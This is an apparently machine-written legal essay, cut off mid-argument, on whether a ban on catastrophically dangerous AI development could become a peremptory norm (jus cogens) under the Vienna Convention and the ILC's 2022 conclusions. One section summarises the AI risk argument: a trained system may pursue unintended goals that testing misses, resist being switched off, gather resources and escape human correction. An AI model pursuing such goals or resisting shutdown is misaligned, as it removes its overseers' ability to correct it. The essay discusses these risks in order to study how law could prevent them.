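# Whether a ban on catastrophically dangerous AI development could become a peremptory norm of international law (jus cogens)

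## What a peremptory norm is and what ban is in question

A peremptory norm, also known by its Latin name *jus cogens* ("compelling law"), is a rule of international law that binds every state and that no treaty can set aside. The bans on genocide, slavery and torture are familiar examples. Most international law is weaker. No world legislature exists, so states make the rules themselves, mainly by signing agreements and by following settled practices. A state can usually avoid a rule it dislikes lawfully, by not joining a treaty or by objecting to a customary rule while it is still forming, but neither exempts it from a peremptory norm.

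This is why peremptory norms might interest anyone worried about artificial intelligence (AI) that could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. A treaty against building such AI would bind only its members, and if the danger is as grave as some researchers believe, one builder outside the treaty might be enough to cause the catastrophe. A peremptory norm would bind non-members too. Legal writers have published very little on whether a ban on AI could become such a norm, so most of the answer has to come from the general law of peremptory norms.

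### How a state normally avoids a rule

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, so it does not bind them. Finland did join, but gave notice in 2025 that it was leaving.

Customary international law is unwritten. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law, according to *Identification of customary international law* (2018) by the International Law Commission (ILC), the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. For example, courts around the world decline to try foreign governments for most of their official acts, and they do so as a matter of law even though most states have joined no treaty on the subject.

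Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, states' belief that the law requires or permits what they do. The ILC distinguishes it from "mere usage or habit", a phrase quoted in Just Security's *The 2018 Annual Report of the U.N. International Law Commission*. For example, governments roll out a red carpet for a visiting president out of habit, but they don't arrest foreign ambassadors because they believe the law forbids it.

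Once a custom has formed, it binds even states that said nothing about it. It is therefore part of general international law, the rules that apply equally to all states. The exception is a persistent objector, a state that opposed the rule while it was forming and has kept opposing it. In 1951 the International Court of Justice held that a supposed ten-mile limit on closing off bays could not bind Norway in any case, because Norway had always opposed applying it to the Norwegian coast.

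The United States made a similar argument to defend the death penalty for people who were under 18 when they committed their crimes. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights rejected it in 2002, finding that the ban on such executions had become peremptory and that peremptory norms bind states "irrespective of protest, recognition or acquiescence". The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) relies on that decision. American states stopped these executions only when the US Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2005.

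Although a state cannot opt out of a peremptory norm, it can join with others to keep one from arising. A few objectors cannot stop a customary rule from forming or becoming peremptory, and they lose their exemption from the rule if it does become peremptory. But the International Law Commission accepts that objections from several states might show that the community of states does not regard the rule as peremptory. This could matter a great deal for a ban on dangerous AI development, because the states best placed to break the ban would also have the most reason to resist it early.

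Derogation means setting a rule aside by agreement between particular states. For example, two neighbours may agree to let each other's fishing fleets into waters that general international law reserves to the coastal state, and other states have no grounds to complain. But the two may not agree to tolerate a slave trade between their ports, because the prohibition of slavery is a peremptory norm.

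An obligation *erga omnes* ("toward all") is a duty that a state owes to the international community as a whole, so any state may complain of a breach. In 2022 the International Court of Justice confirmed that The Gambia could bring its case against Myanmar over alleged genocide, although the events had not specially affected The Gambia. The Court was applying duties that the members of the Genocide Convention owe one another, but the International Law Commission takes the same principle to cover duties owed to all states.

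Every peremptory norm creates obligations owed to all states, but a norm need not be peremptory to create them. In 2011, for example, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated duties to preserve the environment of the high seas and the deep seabed as owed to all. A rule against dangerous AI could therefore create such obligations without becoming peremptory.

### Articles 53 and 64 of the Vienna Convention

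The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. Article 53 defines a peremptory norm as one that the "international community of States as a whole" has "accepted and recognized" as allowing no derogation. Only a later norm of general international law with the same character can modify it. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time when states conclude it.

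Under Article 64, if a new peremptory norm emerges, any existing treaty that conflicts with it becomes void and terminates. If two governments had a treaty to build a catastrophically dangerous AI system together, that treaty would end on the day a ban on such systems became a peremptory norm. Article 64 would make no sense if new peremptory norms could not emerge, so nobody can dismiss an AI ban merely because no such rule existed in 1969.

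A state cannot avoid peremptory norms simply by staying out of the Vienna Convention, which is only a treaty. Article 53 defines the term "for the purposes of the present Convention", but the International Law Commission found that states, national courts and international tribunals now use the definition well beyond the law of treaties. They include federal courts in the United States, which has signed the Convention but never ratified it.

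States added the requirement that a peremptory norm be "accepted and recognized" at the Vienna conference in 1968 and 1969. The ILC's 1966 draft, from which they negotiated the Convention, tested only whether a norm allowed derogation. It did not require states to accept the norm as having that quality. Finland, Greece and Spain jointly proposed that the international community must have "recognized" the norm, and the conference's drafting committee then inserted "accepted".

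The committee chose this wording to match the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which uses "recognized" for treaties and general principles of law and "accepted" for custom. Its chair also explained that "as a whole" did not require unanimity and that "a very large majority" of states would be enough.

Some ILC members had already tied peremptory norms to the will of states, so states were not overruling the experts when they changed the wording. One member, de Luna, described *jus cogens* in 1966 as law that states created "as organs of the international community". Still, the new wording changed the test. Under the 1966 text, one could plausibly have argued that some rules are non-derogable by their nature, whatever governments think of them, but Article 53 requires showing what governments think. Anyone who argues that an AI ban is peremptory solely because human survival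 is important must therefore explain why the words that states deliberately added do not defeat that argument.

Some delegates were unhappy with the result. France objected that the article did not indicate how to recognize a peremptory norm, and called the idea "new and imprecise". Norway asked which peremptory rules already existed and how such rules came into being. Some feared that governments would declare inconvenient treaties void on their own authority, so the conference added a procedure under which a dispute about a peremptory norm can go to the International Court of Justice unless the parties choose arbitration. Several states later rejected that procedure through reservations. France cast the only vote against the finished Convention and has never joined it.

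### The 2022 conclusions

For decades nobody answered Norway's questions systematically. The ILC took up the subject in 2015 and made the South African lawyer Dire Tladi its special rapporteur, the member who drafts proposals for the rest. After five reports from Tladi and comments from governments, the ILC adopted 23 draft conclusions in 2022 on how to identify peremptory norms and what follows from breaching them. They are now the fullest guide to the subject, and they set out a two-step test. A rule must already be part of general international law, and a very large and representative majority of states must accept that it allows no derogation.

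The conclusions are not a treaty, and no state has signed them. They carry modest weight by their own standard, because the International Law Commission counts the work of expert bodies like itself as only a "subsidiary means" of determining whether a norm is peremptory. The Commission asked the UN General Assembly to take note of the conclusions, annex them to a resolution, circulate them as widely as possible, and commend them to states and others who might have to apply them.

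The Assembly could not agree, despite several rounds of informal talks that Slovakia's representative coordinated in 2022 in the Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee. A United Nations press report described a "deadlock" over some of the ILC's work. The Assembly put the matter off to its next session, according to the ILC's online history of the project, *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*.

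The UN General Assembly returned to the subject on 7 December 2023. In a separate resolution, *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2023), it welcomed the end of the ILC's work and took note of the conclusions, the annex and the commentaries, as well as the "range of comments and observations" that governments had made. It did not annex the conclusions or commend them to anyone. The Assembly's Sixth Committee had approved the text without a vote, but ten speakers then asked to explain their positions, according to the committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2023).

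Their explanations show how much they disagreed despite the consensus. Lebanon, speaking for sixteen delegations that included Mexico, South Africa and Switzerland, complained that the resolution took up only one part of the ILC's recommendation and warned against treating the views of "a vocal minority" as the general will. The United Kingdom Mission to the United Nations, in its *Explanation of Position* (2023), called the resolution a fair balance. It said the ILC's conclusions "do not in all respects reflect current law or practice" and that it was therefore essential to read them alongside states' comments.

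This weakens the conclusions, but going by the record, I think it does so less than it might seem.

 

Even a full commendation would not have meant endorsement, as Lebanon pointed out, because the Assembly routinely commends ILC texts without prejudging states' views of them. The core of the conclusions is the Article 53 definition, which states themselves wrote and which governments as different as Canada, China, Iran and Poland had urged the ILC to build on. A state resisting an AI ban could still cite the British objection and dispute the details of the method, but it would find it much harder to argue that acceptance by states is irrelevant.

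The ILC attached an annex with eight norms:

- the ban on aggression
- the ban on genocide
- the ban on crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict)
- the ban on racial discrimination and apartheid
- the ban on slavery
- the ban on torture
- peoples' right of self-determination

The International Law Commission compiled this list from norms it had called peremptory in earlier work. It kept the earlier wording and did not try to define what each norm covers. The Commission warns against treating the list as an official register of peremptory law, saying that it "did not apply the methodology" of its own conclusions in drawing it up. Testing each norm properly would have taken a detailed study of many candidates, which the Commission regarded as outside the project. The annex therefore does not show how much acceptance was enough for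 the prohibitions of torture and slavery, or how much would be enough for a ban on AI development.

The list in the annex is also incomplete, as the ILC itself acknowledges. Other peremptory norms may already exist or emerge later, and the list omits some that the Commission had named earlier. In 1966 it mentioned the ban on piracy and the sovereign equality of states. A 1976 draft referred to obligations essential to preserving the human environment, such as a ban on massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas. The pollution ban is the closest thing in the ILC's record to a rule against endangering everyone at once.

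None of the eight norms forbids developing a technology, which makes an AI ban unusual but does not rule it out. The International Law Commission observes that the values behind peremptory norms have mostly been humanitarian, but that they can change over time, and that other values can support such a norm if the international community shares them.

### The proposed ban and the danger behind it

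The ban considered here would forbid states to develop, or allow on their territory, AI that could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Its scope would depend heavily on how "could" is defined. It is meant to prevent existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

The usual argument that AI poses such a risk starts from how it is trained. Developers reward outputs that score well rather than writing a model's aims directly, and this can produce a system that pursues something nobody intended, in ways that testing fails to reveal. Almost any long-range aim would be easier for a system to achieve if it stayed switched on and gained money, computing power and influence. People can often catch and correct a system of modest ability, but they might fail to correct a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly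 every field, and they might not get a second attempt. Humanity could also lose control gradually, by handing over decisions to AI until it could no longer take them back. Another danger is deliberate misuse, such as using AI to design a pathogen.

Each step is open to dispute. Some researchers doubt that trained systems will pursue long-term goals, and others expect methods of control to improve along with the systems. But many people in the field share the concern. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned in the Bletchley Declaration of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The declaration did not use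 the word "extinction" or ban anything.

There are three views on whether a ban could become a peremptory norm. The most orthodox is that only acceptance by states can create such a norm, so nearly all states would have to agree that they may not set the ban aside by agreement. A more radical view is that the need to protect human survival is enough to make the ban peremptory, since every other rule of law presupposes that there are people left to live under it. Sceptics argue that peremptory law is the wrong instrument, and that peremptory status would do little to restrain a state determined to build the technology.

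## The view that only acceptance by states can create a peremptory norm

On the orthodox view, a ban on catastrophically dangerous AI would not be peremptory until enough states accepted it as such, however grave the danger. The two-step test in conclusions 4 to 9 of the ILC's 2022 text is the fullest statement of this view, and the special rapporteur, Dire Tladi, is its main defender.

The International Law Commission puts the burden on anyone who claims that a norm is peremptory to show that it passes both steps.

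### Step one: general international law

General international law applies to all states, and governments told the International Law Commission almost unanimously that peremptory norms cannot exist for just one region or one pair of states. European governments therefore could not create a peremptory AI ban for Europe alone.

Peremptory norms usually start as custom. The International Court of Justice held in 2012 that the ban on torture was "part of customary international law" and had become a peremptory norm.

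In *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001), a prisoner on death row in Ohio argued that international law forbade his execution. A US federal appeals court noted that only 61 countries, about 32 percent, had completely abolished the death penalty. It held that abolition was not a customary rule and so could not have become a peremptory one. A ban on catastrophically dangerous AI development would likewise fail to become peremptory if most governments thought it wise but not legally required.

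A treaty is a less certain starting point, because it normally binds only its members. The ILC says that treaty provisions "may also serve" as a basis for peremptory norms, but it found little practice to support this. Tladi had proposed weaker wording, under which a treaty rule could only reflect a general rule that was capable of becoming peremptory. In *The International Law Commission's Draft Conclusions on Peremptory Norms*, Tladi argues that the commentary still favours this narrower view. The commentary relies on a 1969 judgment in which the International Court of Justice described three ways that treaty rules and general rules can come to match: states may write an existing custom into a treaty, the treaty may help an emerging custom become established, or later practice may turn the treaty rule into a general one.

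Even if 150 states signed a treaty against dangerous AI, an article declaring that no derogation was permitted would not make the ban peremptory. In 1966 the International Law Commission denied that a treaty provision becomes peremptory "merely because the parties have stipulated" that nobody may derogate from it. The treaty could still help the ban gain that status in the longer run, if states outside it began to follow the ban and to regard it as law.

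The remaining possible basis for a peremptory norm is a general principle of law, meaning one that legal systems around the world share. In 2003 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights declared equality before the law peremptory on this basis. If nearly every country made it a crime to build catastrophically dangerous AI, a lawyer could try a similar argument, but it would have few precedents.

### Step two: acceptance that states may not set the rule aside

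Step two also concerns what states believe, but it requires more than *opinio juris*. There must be evidence that states believe they may not contract out of the rule.

For example, states believe that the law requires their courts to give foreign governments immunity, a belief known as *opinio juris*. The rule is not peremptory, because states also accept that two of them may sign a treaty allowing their citizens to sue each other's governments. Some lawyers call the stronger belief, that states may not agree to set a rule aside, *opinio juris cogentis*, roughly "the belief that a law is compelling".

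A ban on developing catastrophically dangerous AI systems could become binding custom without becoming peremptory. This would happen if nearly all states accepted that they must not build such systems, but many still thought that a few allies could lawfully agree to a joint project under strict safeguards.

Ulf Linderfalk, a legal scholar, describes another reading of Article 53, on which the evidence would have to show that states generally do not derogate from the norm. As Tladi points out, the ILC instead looks for evidence that states believe they may not derogate from it. That test is harder for an AI ban to pass. Governments don't sign treaties to build AI that might destroy humanity, but that hardly proves they would regard such a treaty as void, since they may never have wanted one.

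Neither step measures how much a norm matters. In its commentary to conclusion 4, the International Law Commission says it is "not sufficient to point to the importance or the role of a norm", because importance is not among the conditions set by Article 53. Many important rules are not peremptory. For example, the rules on who may fly through whose airspace prevent many collisions and conflicts, yet states routinely vary them by agreement.

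Conclusion 2 describes peremptory norms as ones that "reflect and protect fundamental values". According to the ILC's commentary, evidence that a norm protects such values may support or confirm its peremptory rank, but it cannot replace evidence that states accept the norm as peremptory.

The wording was nevertheless contentious. The United States feared that lawyers would use it to derive peremptory norms from "vague and contestable" principles of natural law, and China thought it conflicted with Article 53. Tladi replied in a 2017 report to the International Law Commission that values only describe peremptory norms, and that the criteria for identifying such norms were still those in Article 53. According to the chair of its drafting committee, the Commission moved the sentence about values ahead of the definition in 2022, partly to make clear that the sentence added nothing to the criteria.

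### A very large and representative majority

The International Law Commission (ILC) raised the threshold for acceptance by states between 2017 and 2022. Tladi's 2017 draft required only "a large majority of States". In that year's ILC debate, one member wanted the text to make clear that the threshold was higher than for ordinary custom, and suggested wording like "very large majority". The ILC used that phrase in its 2019 draft and added "and representative" in 2022, on Tladi's proposal.

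Acceptance by a simple majority of states is not enough. The International Law Commission says acceptance also has to extend across regions, legal systems and cultures. Acceptance by 150 of the United Nations' 193 members might be enough if the other 43 were scattered around the world, but not if they included most of Asia.

No single state can veto a peremptory norm. At the Vienna conference in 1968, the United States proposed that a rule be peremptory only if the world's national and regional legal systems recognized it in common. Cuba objected that any government could then defeat a peremptory rule by pointing to its own legislation, and the proposal failed.

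At step two, then, neither the United States nor China could block a peremptory AI ban alone. The commentary gives no extra weight to the states best able to build the technology. Those states would probably have more influence at step one, because the International Court of Justice, when deciding in 1969 whether a new customary rule had formed, looked for the practice of states "whose interests are specially affected". If the United States and China both openly continued the forbidden development, the ban might never become custom, and the question of whether it was peremptory would not arise.

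Tladi concedes that the ILC left open what "a very large majority" means, and presents this as useful flexibility for whoever applies the test. But it also means nobody can say in advance how many governments would have to accept an AI ban as peremptory.

### What counts as evidence

Conclusion 8 lists materials that can reveal a state's view of a norm, and the list is open-ended:

- public statements, official publications and diplomatic correspondence
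- legal opinions by government lawyers
- constitutional provisions, legislation and administrative acts
- decisions of national courts
- treaty provisions
- resolutions adopted in international organizations or at intergovernmental conferences
- other conduct, such as a vote on a resolution or an explanation of that vote

The same kinds of material can prove *opinio juris* and acceptance of a norm as peremptory, so which one they prove depends on their content. A hundred national laws against dangerous AI would show that governments want to forbid it, but would be little evidence of whether governments think they could make an exception by treaty.

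A 1979 American memorandum is a good example of evidence that addresses the point. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the State Department's legal adviser considered a treaty between the two countries. He advised that if it really supported such an intervention, "it would be void under contemporary principles of international law", because it would conflict with the peremptory ban on the use of force. For an AI ban, the closest equivalent would be a government's legal opinion that an agreement to build the forbidden systems would be void.

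One document of this kind proves only one state's position. The International Law Commission asks for all the materials to be weighed together and in context. The weight of a resolution depends partly on the votes, the abstentions and what governments said when they voted. For a treaty, the number of ratifications and the reservations also matter. A government's assertion that a norm is peremptory counts even without a supporting argument, because it shows the government's position.

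The word "derogation" can mislead here because it has another meaning in human rights treaties, where a right is non-derogable if a government may not suspend it even in an emergency. In the 2002 case on executing people for crimes they committed as minors, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights relied on treaties that it described as recognizing the ban as non-derogable. That is helpful evidence, but a rule that a government may not suspend a right does not quite establish that states may not agree with each other to set it aside. The same would be true of an AI treaty that allowed no exception for national emergencies.

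#### Courts, experts and campaigners

Under conclusion 9, court judgments, reports by expert bodies and scholarly writings are "subsidiary means". They help to find and interpret the evidence of acceptance but are not evidence themselves. The International Law Commission gives judgments more weight than scholarship and warns that writers do not always distinguish the law as it is from the law they would like.

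National court judgments can be used in two ways. If a Brazilian court held that an AI ban was peremptory, the judgment would be direct evidence of Brazil's position. It would also be a subsidiary means of determining what other states accept, though its weight for that purpose would depend on how well the court reasoned about the question.

Organizations and people outside government can supply context for assessing what states accept, but their views do not count toward the majority. Canada asked the ILC to give international and non-governmental organizations a larger role. The ILC declined because it considered that international law still leaves the decision to states. It had reached the same conclusion in 1982, after considering whether to drop the words "of States" from the equivalent article on treaties with international organizations.

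Among actors other than states, the chair of the International Law Commission's drafting committee singled out the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose mandate gives it a part in assessing what states accept. Resolutions of an international organization can also be evidence of what states accept, to the extent that they show the views of its members. But under this view, warnings by AI researchers or promises by AI companies would have legal weight only through their effect on governments. This is a difficulty for an AI ban, because much of the expertise and nearly all of the leading systems are in private hands.

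### Why leave the decision to states?

Tladi calls even the less disputed effects of peremptory norms, such as binding states without their consent, "nothing short of revolutionary". The orthodox answer to a state that objects is that nearly all other states, from every part of the world, accept that nobody may set the norm aside. The broader the acceptance, the harder it is to dismiss the norm as something one bloc imposed on the rest.

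Acceptance by states gives a norm a stronger claim to legitimacy than a judge's or philosopher's conviction could. The claim is imperfect, because many governments do not represent their people and a small country counts as one state, just as India does. But an AI ban would restrict a technology that some governments consider vital to their security and prosperity, and they would be more likely to respect it if it did not look as though foreign lawyers had invented it.

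The acceptance test also limits the power of judges and scholars to declare norms peremptory on their own authority. Tladi quotes the American lawyer Anthony D'Amato, who joked in 1990 that the vagueness of *jus cogens* enabled any writer to "christen any ordinary norm of his or her choice" as peremptory. If importance were enough, a court asked about an AI ban would have to decide how likely catastrophe was, which experts dispute, and whether the likely benefits justified the risk. Under the ILC's method, the court could leave both questions to governments and look at what they had accepted.

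The fear that governments will declare inconvenient treaties void on their own authority has also persisted since the Vienna conference. Tladi treats it as a common objection to the idea of peremptory norms. A government might claim, for example, that its promise to share advanced chips had become void because the recipient was using them to build forbidden AI. Requiring evidence of general acceptance doesn't prevent such claims, but it gives other governments a standard for judging them.

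### Criticisms of the method

#### The definition looks circular

Italy told the United Nations in 2001 that the Vienna Convention's definition of peremptory law was "tautological". A norm is peremptory if it allows no derogation, but it allows no derogation because it is peremptory. The definition therefore gives a lawyer no way to tell whether an AI ban is peremptory.

Tladi replies that the ILC has drawn usable criteria from the definition by asking whether states believe a norm is peremptory. That is a question of fact, which one can investigate without first deciding whether the norm really is peremptory, so the reply answers the main charge.

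If a norm becomes peremptory only when states believe that it is, the first states to believe so must be wrong. The same problem arises for *opinio juris*, yet customary rules still form. Governments can say that a rule should be non-derogable, or start treating it that way, before it has that status in law.

Francisco Lobo's *'Here Be Dragons'* suggests another way to make the definition less mysterious. It draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between rules about conduct and rules about other rules. On Lobo's account, the ban on genocide is both, because it forbids killing and also limits the treaties that states can make. One can then read Article 53 as a procedure for imposing such limits. Similarly, a constitution may declare that no ordinary majority can repeal a certain clause, and it is not circular to say that the clause is protected because those with the power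 to protect it did so. States could give an AI ban the same kind of protection.

#### Courts often don't apply the test

The International Law Commission acknowledges that the International Court of Justice has been "reluctant to pronounce" on peremptory norms, and the Court has been brief when it has done so. Its 2012 finding on torture takes up one paragraph, which cites several treaties and declarations, the domestic law of almost all states, and the regular denunciation of torture in national and international forums. This is overwhelming evidence that states forbid torture, but the Court declared the ban peremptory without separately showing that states consider it non-derogable.

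Other courts have departed further from the method. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights argued from importance, calling equality peremptory "because the whole legal structure of national and international public order rests on it". In 2011 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon called the rule against punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time peremptory because international criminal courts had upheld it so often. Under conclusion 9, the criminal courts' judgments could only help to identify acceptance by states.

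A better example for the ILC is from 2010, when the president of the Lebanon tribunal, Antonio Cassese, gathered evidence of what states accepted about the right of access to a court, and only then cited an earlier judgment to reinforce that evidence. The ILC also observes that courts that appeal to the conscience of humanity still support their findings with the acts of states.

This is only a partial answer. A method can be sound even if judges neglect it, but the ILC says it is describing existing law, so it has to account for what judges do. Because courts apply the method loosely, a sympathetic court might call an AI ban peremptory on less evidence than the ILC's conclusions require. A government that disliked the ruling could then use the conclusions to attack it.

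Several governments made the more basic objection that there was too little practice. The Netherlands said that most of the sources in Tladi's first report were scholarly doctrine, and France found his approach "overly theoretical or ideological". Tladi told the International Law Commission that every conclusion he had proposed had some basis in practice. He added that the Commission had accepted the persistent objector rule based essentially on passing remarks in two judgments, one of them in the 1951 case about Norway's coast. A government that relies on that rule has weak grounds for demanding far more evidence for peremptory norms.

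#### The text may be too weak

France found the project too theoretical, but others thought it too timid. Orakhelashvili, in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, calls most of the conclusions "obvious restatements" of the ILC's earlier work. Tladi also raised the problem, asking in the subtitle of an article on the 2019 draft whether the ILC was making wine from water or had produced "more water than wine", a phrase from fellow member Eduardo Valencia-Ospina.

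Tladi admits that the ILC passed up chances to go further, such as adding new norms to its list. One member complained that the old list kept the ILC stuck in 1966. Tladi argues that the ILC's job was to set out existing rules precisely and coherently, so its work should not be judged by its novelty. He writes that the conclusions may not have transformed the law, but they made it usable.

That is a fair defence of a codification. It also explains why the text, which has no worked example, is of so little help with a new kind of candidate such as an AI ban.

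#### Ethics has no independent force

Parmar and Verma (2025), in *Positivism's Eschewal of Naturalism in Jus Cogens*, object to the approach itself. They blame positivism, the view that law consists of what lawmakers have laid down, for keeping universal ethical norms out of *jus cogens*. They argue that mainstream international law is presented as amoral and leaves no room for natural law.

A defender of the International Law Commission can reply that ethics plays its part before governments accept a norm. The Commission acknowledges that people and organizations outside government may play an important part in forming the fundamental values behind peremptory norms, and those values can lead governments to accept a norm. But if too few governments accepted an AI ban, it would not be peremptory on this view, even if the danger was real and the governments were wrong about it.

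## The view that human survival is enough

The more radical view holds that a rule can be peremptory because of what it protects, even if most governments have not accepted it as such. On this view, some acts are so destructive that no agreement could make them lawful, and governments that accept a peremptory norm only recognize a limit that already existed. A ban on developing AI that could end humanity might therefore be peremptory before most governments recognized it as such.

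### Natural law and human conscience

The Austrian lawyer Alfred Verdross did much to bring *jus cogens* into modern international law. He believed in natural law, the idea that some rules bind everyone because they are right, not because anyone enacted them. In a 1937 article on forbidden treaties, he argued that a treaty is immoral, and therefore void, if it stops a state from carrying out its basic moral tasks. *Challenging the Paris Peace Treaties, State Sovereignty, and Western-Dominated International Law* (Lange, 2018) lists these tasks as keeping order, defending the country, caring for citizens' physical and spiritual well-being, and protecting nationals abroad. For example, a treaty would be void if it cut a state's police so far that they could no longer protect people's lives.

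In *Jus Dispositivum and Jus Cogens in International Law*, Verdross (1966) defended the ILC's draft article on peremptory norms against the English lawyer Georg Schwarzenberger. By then Verdross held that peremptory rules were those that served the interest of the whole international community rather than the needs of individual states. Human survival seems as clear a common interest as any. The draft did not yet contain the words "accepted and recognized", which states later added.

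Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a Brazilian judge at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and later at the International Court of Justice, held that the ultimate source of international law was a "universal juridical conscience" rather than the will of states. The International Court of Justice had used similar language in 1951, when it said that genocide shocks the conscience of mankind and denies "the right of existence of entire human groups". Human extinction would deny that right to every group.

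Parmar and Verma, recent defenders of natural law, treat the vagueness of *jus cogens* as a strength because it lets the law adapt. That would help with a danger that nobody foresaw in 1969, but vagueness helps anyone who invokes the doctrine, whatever their purpose.

Verdross's own career is an example. After Hitler introduced conscription in March 1935, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, Verdross argued that the treaty was immoral and void, partly because it left Germany unable to defend itself. The British lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht warned in 1937 that this doctrine was "a constant invitation to those who violate the law". Lauterpacht later accepted a version of it, but his 1953 draft for the ILC made such a treaty void only if the International Court of Justice declared it so. Lange concludes from this that different actors regard different values as fundamental. Nearly everyone values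 human survival, so an AI ban is less exposed to this problem than most candidate norms, but people can still disagree about what survival requires.

### The state as a trustee

Criddle and Fox-Decent (2009), in *YJIL Symposium*, derive peremptory norms from the authority that states claim. They describe the state as a fiduciary, someone who holds power over another person's interests and must use it on that person's behalf. They base this on Immanuel Kant's argument that parents owe their child care because they created it without its consent. States likewise hold powers that their people are vulnerable to and cannot exercise for themselves. A state that enslaves or exterminates its people therefore acts outside the only authority it has.

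For Criddle and Fox-Decent, a peremptory norm must be general, public, clear, feasible and fairly stable, and must serve the people rather than their officials. Many human rights meet these conditions without being peremptory. A norm that meets them becomes peremptory if it is also indispensable either to the "fundamental and equal security of individuals" or to the rule of law.

Their theory fits the proposed ban fairly well, though they were not writing about AI. The lawyer John Dehn commented on their post that the family analogy seemed to cover only a state's treatment of people under its own power, and that it was hard to extend to outsiders. This is a serious problem for explaining the ban on aggression. It matters less for a ban on AI that could cause human extinction, because the people of the state that built the system would die too.

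The theory would also cover private laboratories if the ban were worded correctly. Criddle and Fox-Decent deny that the ban on piracy is peremptory, because pirates act for private ends, but say it might qualify if recast as a limit on state authority. The proposed AI ban already takes that form, because it forbids states to allow dangerous AI development on their territory.

However, the law allows trustees to take risks. A trustee may invest in shares, and a parent may agree to dangerous surgery for a sick child. The law expects them to be careful and loyal, but doesn't forbid every decision that could end in disaster. The fiduciary theory therefore gives a strong reason to condemn recklessly risking everyone's lives, and a weaker one to condemn taking a small risk for the people's benefit.

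### Support in the ILC's own texts

Advocates of the survival view can also quote the International Law Commission (ILC), whose conclusion 2 refers to "fundamental values". The ILC explains that these values are part of the reason for a norm's peremptory rank. Its drafting committee debated the reference to values and kept it as "central to the concept" (ILC 2022). Jordan's delegate told the United Nations that the protection of these values was the most important aspect of peremptory norms.

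Some national courts have gone further. In 2004, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described peremptory norms as "indispensable to the existence of public international law". A US federal appeals court called them "universally binding by their very nature" in 1996. Human survival is literally indispensable to international law, which cannot exist without people.

The most useful passage for arguing for an AI ban is older. The draft commentary to Article 40 in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) describes peremptory norms as bans on conduct that is intolerable because it threatens "the survival of States and their peoples and the most basic human values". Italy repeated the phrase almost word for word at the United Nations later that year.

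But the full passage refers to conduct that "has come to be seen as intolerable", so how people see the conduct matters as well as how dangerous it is. Three paragraphs later, the International Law Commission says that new peremptory norms arise through acceptance and recognition by states. Its examples include slavery and torture, which can be monstrous without threatening the survival of a whole people. The passage explains why certain bans deserve peremptory status, but it doesn't offer survival as a separate way to gain that status.

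The Holy See's *UNGA 77* (2022) calls this combination of moral foundations and positivist method an "intrinsic contradiction". Its delegation asked how the ILC could define peremptory norms by fundamental values and then identify them by what states do. Ramcharan complains in *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns* that the resulting text has little relevance to climate change and other grave threats. Neither complaint shows that a value can create a peremptory norm by itself, and the ILC still holds that a rule's importance does not prove that it is peremptory.

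### The survival argument

With these ideas applied to AI, the case for a peremptory ban looks like this:

1. Every value that peremptory norms protect presupposes living people.
2. Extinction is irreversible.
3. No state may consent to extinction on behalf of others.
4. Therefore, no state may run a serious risk of causing extinction, and no agreement can permit it to.

#### Does every value presuppose living people?

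The eight norms in the ILC's annex almost indisputably depend on human survival, since there can be no freedom from torture or slavery without people to enjoy it. But people also need food, and nobody concludes that the rules of the grain trade are peremptory. A value can be indispensable without making every rule that helps protect it peremptory. Licensing, inspections and compulsory safety tests might also protect human survival from AI, so the importance of survival is not enough to single out a ban on development.

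Another problem is that the 2001 draft commentary says peremptory norms are "not concerned with the systemic assumptions of the international legal system", such as the principle that states must keep their treaties. International law presupposes that principle, yet states may release each other from a treaty. An advocate who says that survival is peremptory because all law depends on it therefore relies on a kind of reasoning that the ILC rejected. It would be safer to argue that causing extinction is intolerable conduct, like genocide.

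The argument also covers only half of the proposed ban. If AI permanently disempowered humanity but left people alive, the value at stake would be people's control over their own future, not their survival. The right of self-determination, which is already on the ILC's list, would be a better starting point for the other half.

#### Is irreversibility decisive?

After most wrongs, a state can pay compensation, rebuild what it destroyed or at least change its ways, but extinction would leave no one to compensate and no court to order payment. Societies usually learn to regulate a technology through accidents, and no one would survive to learn from an accident that caused extinction. This is a good reason to act before anyone has proof of the danger.

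A ban can also do irreversible harm. Lifting it later would not bring back people who died of diseases that a forbidden system would have cured, and a ban that nobody could ever lift might permanently damage humanity's prospects. But unlike extinction, a mistaken ban leaves people alive who can reconsider it, provided the law lets them.

#### Who can consent?

Two states cannot sign away the lives of people in a third. International law partly reflects this idea, since a treaty binds only its parties. But that is an ordinary rule, and breaking it wrongs the third state without showing that a peremptory norm is involved.

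The premise also seems to fail if every government agrees. If all 193 UN members approved a project with a substantial chance of killing everyone, no state would be consenting on behalf of another. Condemning the agreement requires a further premise, that governments cannot consent to extinction even for their own people. The fiduciary theory supplies it, since a trustee has no authority to destroy those it serves. Future generations also could not have agreed to the project.

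The premise is much weaker for risks. Airlines fly over towns, and governments build nuclear power stations near borders, without asking everyone who might die in an accident. Outlawing every risk imposed without consent would prohibit almost all industry. International law generally requires states to take proper care to prevent serious harm to their neighbours, but not to get consent from everyone at risk.

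### From extinction to the risk of extinction

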